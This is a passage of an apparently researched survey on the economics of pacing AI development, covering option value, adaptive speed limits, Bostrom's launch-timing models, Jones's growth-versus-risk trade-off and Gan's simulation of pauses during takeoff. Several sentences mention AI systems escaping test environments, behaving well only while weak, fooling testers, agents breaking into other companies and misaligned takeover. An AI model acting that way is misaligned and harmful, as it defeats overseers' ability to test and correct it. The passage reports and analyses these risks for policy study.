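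The main disagreement between the two papers is factual. They differ on where knowledge of harm comes from, and the answer probably depends on the danger. Gans writes about job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, not extinction. He argues that laboratory tests work badly where people change their behaviour in response to AI. A school trial, for example, might show that chatbots make homework useless but miss the better ways of learning that teachers develop later. But a laboratory can find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon, or try to break out of a test environment, before any customer uses it. Other dangers may appear only when somebody trains a stronger model, and neither wider use nor longer testing of the current one would reveal them.

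Gans also assumes that harm shows up within one period of full adoption. If harm takes ten years to appear, as the effect of AI on children's education might, rapid adoption gives ten years of false reassurance.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot scale it back down. Both scaling up and the passage of time reveal whether the technology is good or bad. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gains more than society if the technology is good, or loses less if it is bad.

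Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in charge, makes that the maximum, and revises it as information arrives. The company may go more slowly without penalty. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows privately and however far its interests diverge from society's. The limit stops a company that wants to go too fast. A company that chooses to go more slowly has usually seen a reason to keep its options open, and society, which cares more about the danger, has at least as much reason to want the slower pace.

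They also prove that this is the only such rule a regulator would not later want to abandon. A fixed-length pause, like the six months proposed in 2023, does not adjust to what people learn during it. The result still holds if safety research can turn a dangerous technology into a safe one, provided this is no easier at larger scale.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open what the limit should be, who should decide it and how anyone would enforce it. In June 2026, they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies. The model includes only one company, so it cannot show what happens if a foreign rival ignores the limit.

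### Waiting to legislate

Opponents of early AI laws use the same argument about options. Rinehart (2025) writes in *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a regulator can act now or hold its authority in reserve until it knows more. Passing a law gives up the option to wait, so the law's benefits must also make up for that loss.

The two-period example also applies to a law. Suppose a law prevents harm worth 10 per period but has a probability of 0.1 of locking the industry into a bad technology, at a cost of 150. Passing it now is worth 5, and waiting is worth 9 if legislators learn in the meantime whether the law is flawed. If the flaws appear only after the law takes effect, waiting is worth 0. Rinehart's argument therefore has the same weakness as the argument for delaying AI. A government that waits may learn what problems AI causes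 without learning whether its proposed law would solve them.

Rinehart concedes that this flexibility burdens companies, which have to plan without knowing the rules. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) argues that irreversible investment is especially sensitive to risk, and he stresses the importance of stable and credible policy for encouraging it. But Rinehart also points out that AI is still regulated during the wait, since the US government already has more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and similar documents, as well as its powers over consumer protection and product recalls. He thinks that detecting existential risks matters more than preventing them. This works only if there is still time to act after detection, and people who fear a loss of control doubt that there would be.

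When two choices are both irreversible, option value cannot show which is better until someone decides which is harder to undo. The OECD describes the same problem in climate policy, where waiting avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming.

### Which choice is harder to undo?

David Collingridge called the underlying difficulty the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. In Gans's AI version, the current design has already developed so far when its harms emerge that companies can no longer switch to a safer one. He suggests funding several designs from the start.

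Laws can become embedded too, as when an early rule and an early technology lock each other in. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) describes how American regulators had dozens of nuclear reactor types to choose from in the 1950s. By 1962, the Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts". The light water reactor became dominant worldwide, although experts at the time did not consider it the most promising for either safety or efficiency. Researchers are only now returning to some of the alternatives.

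Other early laws have done less lasting damage. Bryan and Teodoridis note that the first draft of the European Union's AI Act, in 2021, ran to more than 100 pages without mentioning large language models, the technology behind chatbots. But the Act now has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, with transparency and reporting requirements, so legislators could correct that mistake. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

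Human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI would be irreversible, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad law, even if it takes decades, and the country can recover some of what it lost. For those dangers, the argument from option value favours delaying the technology over delaying the law. For biased hiring software or lost jobs, both the harm and the law are hard but not impossible to undo, and Rinehart's case is much stronger.

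Winter and Bullock want governments to keep both options open by avoiding heavy rules for now while hiring experts, securing access to information and preparing flexible legal powers. These preparations take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited public money on them, because they think the burden on companies would be negligible. An adaptive speed limit would need a regulator prepared in this way. The plan's weakness is that somebody still has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to use the powers, and this evidence dilemma divides policymakers.

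### The worst case and the average case

The models so far compare average outcomes, weighted by probability. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, defends maximin for cases where nobody can calculate the probabilities. Under this rule, policymakers choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the two-period example, the worst outcome of adopting now is 20 − 150 = −130, while someone who does not adopt loses nothing. Maximin therefore forbids adoption even if nobody learns anything by waiting.

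Taken literally, maximin would also forbid adoption if the probability of danger were one in a million, even though the expected value of adopting would then be almost the full 20. Tokson avoids this by applying maximin only to a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, and he cites a survey in which most AI experts put the risk of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. But at 10 percent, expected value also favours strong caution, because the loss is so large. The two rules disagree mainly when the probability is small, which is where Tokson's condition makes maximin hard to apply.

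Maximin also depends on which disasters people consider. Winter and Bullock suggest that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. In that case, the worst outcome of going without AI could be as bad as the worst outcome of building it, and maximin would give no reason to prefer either option. Tokson accepts that regulation would be unjustified if the benefits it gave up, though uncertain, probably outweighed the harm it prevented. He also argues that experts can estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. If those estimates are good enough to act on, they can also be used to calculate expected value, which leaves less reason to use maximin.

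Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit guards against a different kind of worst case. It protects society when the company's knowledge and goals are unknown, but the regulator still needs to estimate the probability that the technology is dangerous.

### Numbers nobody has measured

That probability is an input to all three AI models. Acemoglu and Lensman took the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of experts, about 10 percent, and doubled it to allow for lesser harms. They also assumed that a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, which sets the speed of learning. Under that assumption, five years without a disaster reduce a 20 percent probability of disaster only to about 16 percent. If a disaster would take only two years on average, the same five years would reduce it to about 2 percent.

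A long period without a disaster is also weak evidence of safety if an AI system might behave well only while it is too weak to do otherwise. Researchers could use the time to make AI safer, but Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

Even with good numbers, option value may not determine the best policy. A study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, reported by the OECD, found that option value justified somewhat more conservation but mattered much less than how people valued the forests' ordinary benefits. AI policy may similarly depend more on how much good people expect from the technology, and how soon. Acemoglu and Lensman measure both good and harm in units of output, so the disaster in their model makes people poorer but doesn't kill them. Economists who include extinction and mortality have to decide how many years of life a delay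 is worth.

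## Models that weigh extinction risk against lives lost by waiting

How long a delay is worth accepting to reduce the risk of extinction depends first on whose lives count. On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too. On the person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom has done the calculation on each view, 23 years apart, and reached very different answers.

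### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom (2003) estimated that about 10^23 people could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, assuming ten billion people per star. Each second of delay in settling those stars would mean losing more than ten trillion possible lives. That is a reason to develop technology quickly, but Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters more, because galaxies last for billions of years while the delays people can cause last years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he concluded that, on the impersonal view, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

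This comparison leaves out any danger during the delay. By an estimate Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, natural disasters would take at least 8,700 years to cancel a one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival. In their simulation, the current risk from human-made dangers is about 0.1 percent a year, so ten years of waiting would cancel the same gain. Even someone who cares only about the distant future therefore has to consider how dangerous the world is without the new technology.

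Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view in 2003. If nobody alive would live to see other stars settled, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He called this a large disaster, but one on the scale of poverty, hunger and disease. If some people alive might live long enough to benefit, they would want advanced technology to come soon as well as safely. He first calculated how to balance speed against safety in 2026.

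### Launch now or never

The simplest model in the 2026 paper allows only two choices: launch superintelligence today or never launch it. It assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years after a successful launch, and that a failed launch kills everyone at once. If the chance of failure is *x*, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. Bostrom likens the choice to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play is safe.

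The 1,400-year figure is based on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. The risk threshold falls quickly if the gain is smaller. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, launching would be better only if the extinction risk were below 33 percent.

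This does not imply that anyone should launch at a risk of 97 percent, or even 20, because it compares launching with never building superintelligence. Few people who want to slow AI down propose never building it. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, whose proposed ban has no end date, seem to favour building it eventually. If one more year of safety research would cut the risk from 97 to 90 percent, waiting would more than triple the chance of success, and about 2.5 percent of people would die in the meantime.

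### How long to wait

Suppose people alive now die at a rate *m* per year, and the risk *P* of a fatal launch falls at a rate *r* as safety research advances. Someone alive today reaches a successful launch at time *t* with probability e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*). Waiting slightly longer makes the launch safer, which raises this probability in proportion to *rP*, but more people die before the launch, which lowers it in proportion to *m*(1 − *P*). The best time to launch is when these effects are equal, at *P*/(1 − *P*) = *m*/*r*.

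Suppose *P* starts at 50 percent, *r* is 0.1, and people have an average of 40 years left to live, so *m* is 1/40, or 0.025. Under the rule, the time to launch is when *P*/(1 − *P*) is 0.25, which means *P* has fallen to 20 percent. That takes about 9 years. If only the survival of humanity matters, and individual deaths do not count as long as new people are born, then *m* is the background risk of extinction. If that risk is 0.001 a year, the time to launch is when *P* is about 1 percent, which takes about 39 years. More than 60 percent of the people now alive would die during that wait.

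This rule counts only the chance of reaching a safe launch, whereas Bostrom's models also value life before it. If *m*₀ is the death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate afterwards, the time to launch under his formula is when *P* has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). Counting life before launch makes a large difference if people can expect only 60 years after a successful launch, but hardly any if they can expect 1,400, because nine more ordinary years are then a tiny part of the total.

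He then adds other features of how people value their lives. One is discounting, which means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At 3 percent a year, discounting makes the later centuries nearly worthless. Those centuries are the main gain from launching, so discounting favours a longer wait. But if life after launch is also much better than life now, discounting can favour a shorter wait, because people want the better life sooner.

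Risk aversion favours waiting too. Bostrom says few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He models this by valuing a life of *L* years in proportion to *L*^0.74, an exponent taken from health economics studies. A person with these preferences would accept the gamble only if the chance of winning were at least about 60 percent.

The table shows how these assumptions change the example above, in which the risk starts at 50 percent and *r* is 0.1. The last three rows are cumulative.

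| What the model counts | Best wait | Risk of extinction at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Only humanity's survival, with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year | 39 years | 1 percent |
| Only the chance that people alive now reach a safe launch | 9.2 years | 20 percent |
| Years of life before and after launch, with 60 years after it | 20 years | 7 percent |
| The same, with 1,400 years after it | 9.5 years | 19 percent |
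| Adding a discount rate of 3 percent a year | 11.6 years | 16 percent |
| Adding that life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 26 percent |
| Adding risk aversion | 8.5 years | 21 percent |

In the last four rows, the "best" policy carries a roughly one-in-five risk that everyone dies. Changing whose survival counts moves the wait by thirty years, while changing the assumptions about discounting, quality and risk aversion moves it by only a few.

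The result also depends on *r*, the productivity of safety research. If the risk falls at a rate of 1 a year, the best wait is about three years. If it falls at 0.025 or less, the best choice for people alive now is to launch immediately at a risk of 50 percent, because their risk of dying while they wait would outweigh the gain in safety. Bostrom finds throughout his models that long waits make sense only if the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses at a moderate or fairly slow pace. On the person-affecting view, believing that alignment is nearly hopeless is therefore usually a reason to launch sooner. The exception is when the risk is extremely high and research cannot reduce it at all, in which case the best choice in the model is never to launch.

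Under the same rule, a safety technique might backfire. A government that thinks it has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, and cares mainly about its own survival, would launch once the risk fell to about 9 percent. On the impersonal calculation above, humanity should wait until the risk is about 1 percent. If researchers published a method that cut the risk from 15 to 8 percent, the government would launch at once. Without the method, it would have waited and might have launched later at a lower risk.

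### Why the pause comes late

So far *r* has been constant. Bostrom thinks it will vary, and his advice to move fast and then pause depends on this. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) loosely to mean the system about to be launched. Before it exists (his Phase 1), safety researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists (Phase 2), they can test the system itself, run it under tight restrictions and use its abilities to help with the research. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the old pace, and finally a long period of very slow progress.

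Suppose the risk is 30 percent when the system is ready, then falls at a rate of 1.5 a year for six months, 0.5 for the next year and 0.1 after that. The first six months reduce it to about 14 percent and the next year to about 9 percent. Once the rate is 0.1, launching is best at any risk below 20 percent under the rule for people alive now. The best pause is therefore a year and a half. Waiting another year would cut the risk by less than one percentage point, while 2.5 percent of people would die during that year.

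If people could also choose how long Phase 1 lasts, shortening this period of weaker systems would be better in many of Bostrom's scenarios. As many people die during a year with only weaker systems as during a year with the finished one, but safety improves less. This is why he considers moving quickly to the capability, then slowing down before full deployment. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

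Bostrom's advice depends on his guess about the phases, which he gives without data. If the most dangerous behaviour appears only when a system is widely deployed, or if a capable system can fool its testers, the burst of progress may be small. Time in Phase 1 would then be worth more, and hurrying through it would be a mistake. The plan also assumes that somebody will be able to pause at the end. Bostrom thinks the best kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead over its rivals, but he says the current lead, whoever holds it, is only a few months.

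In another version, nobody knows the risk when the system is ready. It could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely, which average 50 percent. Developers run a test each time safety research has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk would fail the test 30 percent of the time. By the first test, the average estimate is 40 percent. Passing lowers it to about 24 percent, and failing raises it to about 64. The best launch date then depends on the test results, much like Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that the tests are valuable only if whoever decides on the launch is willing to act on the results.

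### What growth is worth

Bostrom measures the benefits of superintelligence mainly in years of life. The economist Charles I. Jones starts with income in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his first model, running an advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Both numbers are illustrative. He estimates that Americans currently value a year of life at about $250,000, about six times what a person consumes in a year.

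One more year of AI adds 10 percent of a year's consumption but carries a 1 percent chance of losing life worth six times that consumption, an expected loss of 6 percent. The gain is larger, so society should run the AI. As people get richer, though, a year of life becomes worth more compared with extra consumption. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

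How soon society should stop the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about 33 percent. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and society should stop the AI after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. These results assume an annual risk of 1 percent. If it is 2 percent, society should never switch the AI on, even if γ is 1.

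In a second model, adopting the AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. With γ at 2, raising growth from 2 to 10 percent a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption, delivered immediately, would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent. But if the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, growth of 10 percent justifies a risk of up to 29 percent. With γ at 3, halving the death rate raises the limit from 1.9 to 26.5 percent. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", while the ceiling limits the benefit of extra money.

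These limits are close enough to current estimates of the danger to matter. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 percent, and between 38 and 51 percent of about 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on that scale. A 5 percent risk is almost exactly at Jones's limit when γ is 2 and AI brings only growth, but far below it if AI also doubles the length of life. Under the timing rule for people alive now, a 5 percent risk would also be acceptable unless safety research could cut it by more than a third within a year.

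In Jones's second model, the effect of giving more weight to the future depends on whether AI extends lives. If AI brings only wealth, the limit falls toward zero as the discount rate does, much as Bostrom's 2003 argument would suggest. If AI also extends lives, the limit rises to about 91 percent, because every later generation lives longer as well. This is compatible with Bostrom's ten million years because the baseline is different. In Jones's model, a society that turns AI down never gets another chance, so all future generations lose the longer lives, whereas in Bostrom's essay a delay only postpones the benefits.

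Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out safety research, and that it may be best to wait until such research can reduce the risk no further. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* so that pauses and investment can reduce the risk. The original code contained an error that made it miss some optimal solutions. In the version corrected in August 2025, a pause is optimal in some cases where it was not in the first. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that even an unlikely catastrophe justifies substantial spending on safety and alignment, and that current spending is too low. Society can spend that money with or without delaying AI.

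Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. He notes that many people would consider the first much worse, which would lower his limits. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives a reason for considering it worse that doesn't depend on counting future generations. People can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but extinction would kill their children too.

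### Growth as a way out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for moving quickly through a dangerous period works only if the danger eventually ends, and they think growing wealth may end it. In their model, technology raises the annual risk of catastrophe, but a society can lower that risk by giving up some consumption, for instance by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. A poor society accepts the danger because it needs the income, but as it grows richer it gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it spends more on safety. The risk therefore rises and then falls as the economy grows. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have used it to describe pollution.

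The ceiling on well-being matters as much here as in Jones's model. Under the best policy, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1, which is when well-being has a ceiling. Otherwise consumption stays so attractive that society never reduces the danger fast enough.

In their simulation, which could start in 1949 when a nuclear war between superpowers became possible, the present annual risk is 0.1 percent and starts to fall about 25 years from now. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. A sudden leap that put the world ten years ahead would cut the cumulative hazard by 0.011, because people would skip ten years of danger. This would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. By Bostrom's 2003 reckoning, that gain would be worth millions of years of delay. But if the leap itself added more than 0.011 to the cumulative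 hazard, it would make survival less likely.

To see how speed affects the two kinds of hazard, suppose technology has to climb a fixed number of steps at *v* steps a year. If state hazard is *s* a year, each step adds *s*/*v* of it. If the step hazard per year grows with the square of the speed, as *kv*², each step also adds *kv*. Doubling the speed then halves the state hazard per step and doubles the step hazard per step, and the safest speed is the square root of *s*/*k*. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use much the same reasoning to reach a safest speed above zero, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes. Whether AI is now moving faster or slower than that speed depends on *s* and *k*, which nobody has measured.

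Their planner also faces no rival countries. In the online discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are, and that the risk could be low at any level of income if countries solved that problem. The objection seems strong for AI, since governments and companies have plenty of money but justify the race by pointing to their rivals, and wealth can pay for safety only if those who have it are willing to let someone else go first.

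### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's exclusive focus on people alive today, which he finds especially odd from a philosopher whose earlier work did so much to establish concern for the far future. Bostrom writes that his paper does not by itself support any particular policy, but Häggström replies that a researcher is responsible for what he publishes now and what he leaves until later, when it may be too late. In online discussion, Bostrom answered that he does not hold this person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it deserves a vote in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly of rival ethical theories. He added that voters and governments pay little attention to people who have not yet been conceived.

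That last point is true of most public spending, but people can care less about future generations and still care about them somewhat. Even a little concern changes the answer a great deal. Suppose, as one reader of the paper proposed, that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the example from the table, with 1,400 years after launch and no discounting, the best wait then grows from 9.5 years to about 20, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from 19 percent to about 7.

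Häggström also objects that the model counts well-being instead of what people want, and that it does not mention consent. He suspects, without citing a survey, that if someone asked an average person what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, the answer would be nowhere near 95 percent, or even 1 percent. Bostrom does discuss people's wishes for others, arguing that an old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake and a young person an earlier one for a parent's, so the two roughly cancel out. Häggström points out that this covers only people already alive. Nothing in the model can offset a parent's wish for the family to continue after everyone now living has died.

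Some readers objected that the 97 percent threshold would also justify killing 97 percent of people to lengthen the lives of the other 3 percent. The arithmetic is the same, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years, more than 40. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can stand for the share of humanity that dies. He replied that the threshold shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the killing would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives.

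The first reply is fair about the 97 percent, but the timing models do favor launching at particular levels of risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety research cuts it by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch in the version without discounting is when the risk has fallen to about 32 percent. In the model, this is equivalent to killing a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest. The lottery is also better than the launch in one respect, because some 240 million people would survive even if 97 percent died, and they could rebuild, while extinction leaves nobody. Anyone who rejects the lottery and gives any weight to future generations therefore needs a reason to accept the launch. The difference between killing people and allowing them to die might be such a reason, although people who launch a system that they expect to be fatal one time in three are hardly just allowing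 deaths.

Some readers also called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, and a few thought it far too low. Bostrom considers it conservative, because most deaths at the age of 20 come from accidents and other external causes that superintelligence could also reduce. The exact figure has a fairly small effect on the best time to launch. In the example, the best wait is 9.5 years with a figure of 1,400 years, about 11.4 with 200, and 9.2 with infinitely many.

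The models assume that everyone gets the extra years as soon as the system launches, which is doubtful. Bostrom himself expects new treatments from systems just short of AGI to spend a long time in clinical trials before they reach most of the world. If a successful launch gave 1,400 years to one person in ten and left the rest with their 40, the average would be 176 years, and the threshold in the simplest model would fall from 97 to 77 percent. The models also treat death as the worst outcome, so they leave out futures in which people survive in conditions worse than death under an AI or its owners.

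Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this would favour a longer delay, since most people alive now could then expect to survive until a safer launch. If ordinary research, or AI systems weaker than superintelligence, cut the death rate from 2.5 to 0.5 percent a year, the recommended delay under the rule for people alive now would rise from 9 years to about 24.

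## Simulations of slower frontier development

In Bostrom's model, the risk of a fatal launch falls at an assumed rate while people wait. A simulation can model what makes the risk fall by following a laboratory month by month as it allocates its chips. Gan's model, from November 2026, does this with few enough equations that a reader can trace each result to the assumption behind it.

### Three uses for the same chips

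Gan simulates what he calls the takeoff period. It begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a company's software engineering, and ends with AI that outdoes the best human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The laboratory spends half its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the research compute doubles the speed of research, and better models also speed it up. Together, these effects make research 28 times as fast by the end as at the start. The laboratory covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

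Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which protects every later model. The hazard in any month is

(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the state hazard of the current model, *k* is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and *v* is the speed at which capability rises. A month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Extra compute helps less and less. If the laboratory put all its chips into safety, twenty times the usual share, it would learn only 2.74 times as fast.

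With no regulation, the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Gan's regulator wants to promise that the monthly hazard will stay at or below 0.049 for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. It also wants to promise that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, because a rival could overtake the leader at any point on the way.

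Keeping both promises requires a minimum amount of safety knowledge. Without any, the final model's state hazard alone would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with every chip devoted to safety, so the research needs at least about 17 of the 30 months before the deadline. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could satisfy both promises.

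### Learn first, catch up later

Under Gan's main policy, the laboratory uses all its compute for safety research for 12 months, and capability does not advance. By then it has four times as many chips, so it can repeat the full-speed capability growth exactly a year late using an eighth of its compute instead of half. The other seven-eighths stays on safety, and customers get nothing until month 30.

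This policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and costs 13 percent of the value of five years of services. The 8 percent applies when safety research is only 69 percent as productive as Gan's central assumption. The policy doesn't work if productivity is any lower. At the central assumption, the risk is 2 percent.

The 13 percent loss looks small partly because of the five-year horizon. Customers lose all services in the first two years, but compute and quality grow so fast that those years supply only about 7 percent of the five-year total. A regulator who could rule out anything below the central assumption might shorten the learning phase to 7.5 months and leave customers 39 percent of the compute during the climb. The loss would then fall to 4.1 percent of five-year services, though customers would still lose about half of the first two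 years' services, and the risk would again be about 8 percent.

The ceiling alone does not keep the risk low, since a hazard that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The simulated risk is low because the hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end.

### What a month is worth

A month's pause allows a month of research, which removes a share of the hazard still ahead. It also keeps the current model in use for another month, which adds hazard. At the start of the takeoff period, the hazard ahead is 1.39 and a month of research lowers it by about 0.12, while the current model is weak and adds only 0.002. By month 15.9, the hazard ahead is about 0.93 and a month of research lowers it by about 0.08. The current model now adds about 0.08 a month too, so a pause after that date raises the risk. If the laboratory also moves its capability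 compute to safety during the pause, pausing lowers the risk until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, pausing lowers the risk only until month 14.8.

This seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause late, which assumes that researchers learn much more from stronger systems. Gan tested that assumption by tripling the productivity of safety research by the end of the period, and the best time to start a 12-month pause was still the beginning. Making half of the early knowledge useless by the end also made little difference. With both changes together, the best start moved to month 9, and the pause left a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. In this scenario, then, the choice of start date changes the risk by about three percentage points, while pausing at all lowers it by about 45. The two positions are also closer than they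 sound, since Gan's scenario starts with an AI that can already replace software engineers.

A real regulator would not know which month of the takeoff period it was in. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a total pause is unwise for this reason. A pause that came too early would freeze development when safety work achieves little, and nobody would learn when the critical period will begin. The essay recommends limits that officials can tighten or loosen, such as a cap on compute that rises at an adjustable rate.

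Slowing down can also do harm even when it is timed correctly. If safety research achieved nothing, requiring the laboratory to reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety would raise the probability of catastrophe in Gan's simulation by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory would spend longer with each risky model. Making researchers use older models would raise it by 16.8 points.

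### Where the inputs come from

The central assumption about safety research is a judgment, as are the 75 percent, the 18 months, the three companies and the year of lead. All of them come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered its numbers "for the sake of example". In that example, a good system of risk limits cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treated this system as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to produce that drop, which gave 8.3 percent a month. The simulation therefore cannot be evidence that a year of safety research would greatly reduce the risk, because Gan built that assumption into it.

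Gan states that these are not estimates, and he tests some alternatives. He cites forecasters at Samotsvety, who gave only a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. If the starting risk and the ceiling are lowered in proportion, safety research has to be just as productive. A slower takeoff of 36 months makes the promises slightly easier to keep but raises the cost of the main policy from 13 to 43 percent of five-year services, because customers would wait until month 48 of 60.

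The ranking of the rules is more robust than any single estimate. Across ten versions of the safety technology, minimum compute shares lowered the risk by 15 to 71 points, and an early pause with safety research lowered it by 21 to 68. The effect of requiring researchers to use models 21 months old ranged from a 12-point increase in risk to a 36-point decrease. Rules that move compute into safety early performed best most consistently.

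### Caps, floors and waiting periods

The AI Futures Project's own simulation forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone and later ones. In the simulation, an AI model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and how efficiently the software uses that power. People and AI models improve the software by running experiments, so a better model speeds up the development of the next one. To test a policy, the project restricts one of these inputs and measures how much the milestone dates change.

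AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out several restrictions that a government could impose. One is the rule already described, which caps capability research by reserving nearly all compute for customers and published safety research. The project asks for publication because a regulator could hardly tell safety research from capability research. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would have to share the results with its competitors after paying for the compute.

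Another restriction would let companies use a model for AI research only if its training had finished at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most at high levels of capability, where the danger is greatest, whereas a fixed cap on research compute would cause most of its delay early on. The restriction would also have little effect if AI turned out not to speed up research much, so people who doubt its usefulness for research have less reason to object.

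Amodei's November essay proposes the same kind of waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a much more capable new model could not help to build its successors. Lifland tested this proposal in the project's simulation, generously assuming that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. In the median result, the waiting period delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

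Anthropic has said it will experiment with a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that keeping it up throughout takeoff would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks. Delaying a single pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continued, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Pretraining is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect of delaying a pretraining run. All these figures are medians of wide distributions.

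Lifland calls the 14-day period "non-negligible" and good practice for longer ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might separate the start of recursive self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six 14-day periods total 84 days, even if each counted in full.

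### Why six weeks can shrink to three days

A delay slows capability progress only to the extent that it prevents work. A developer that postpones a pretraining run for six weeks still has its chips, staff and older models. The staff keep testing better methods, so the delayed run includes six weeks of improvements that it would otherwise have missed.

Gan's model shows the same effect on a larger scale. If a laboratory stops capability research for the first 12 months of the takeoff period and then returns to its usual half share of compute, it has four times as many chips as when it stopped, which doubles its research speed at any given capability. Research that would have taken 18 months then takes a little over 11, so the laboratory finishes 5.2 months late. If the supply of chips had stopped growing during the pause, the delay would have been the full 12 months.

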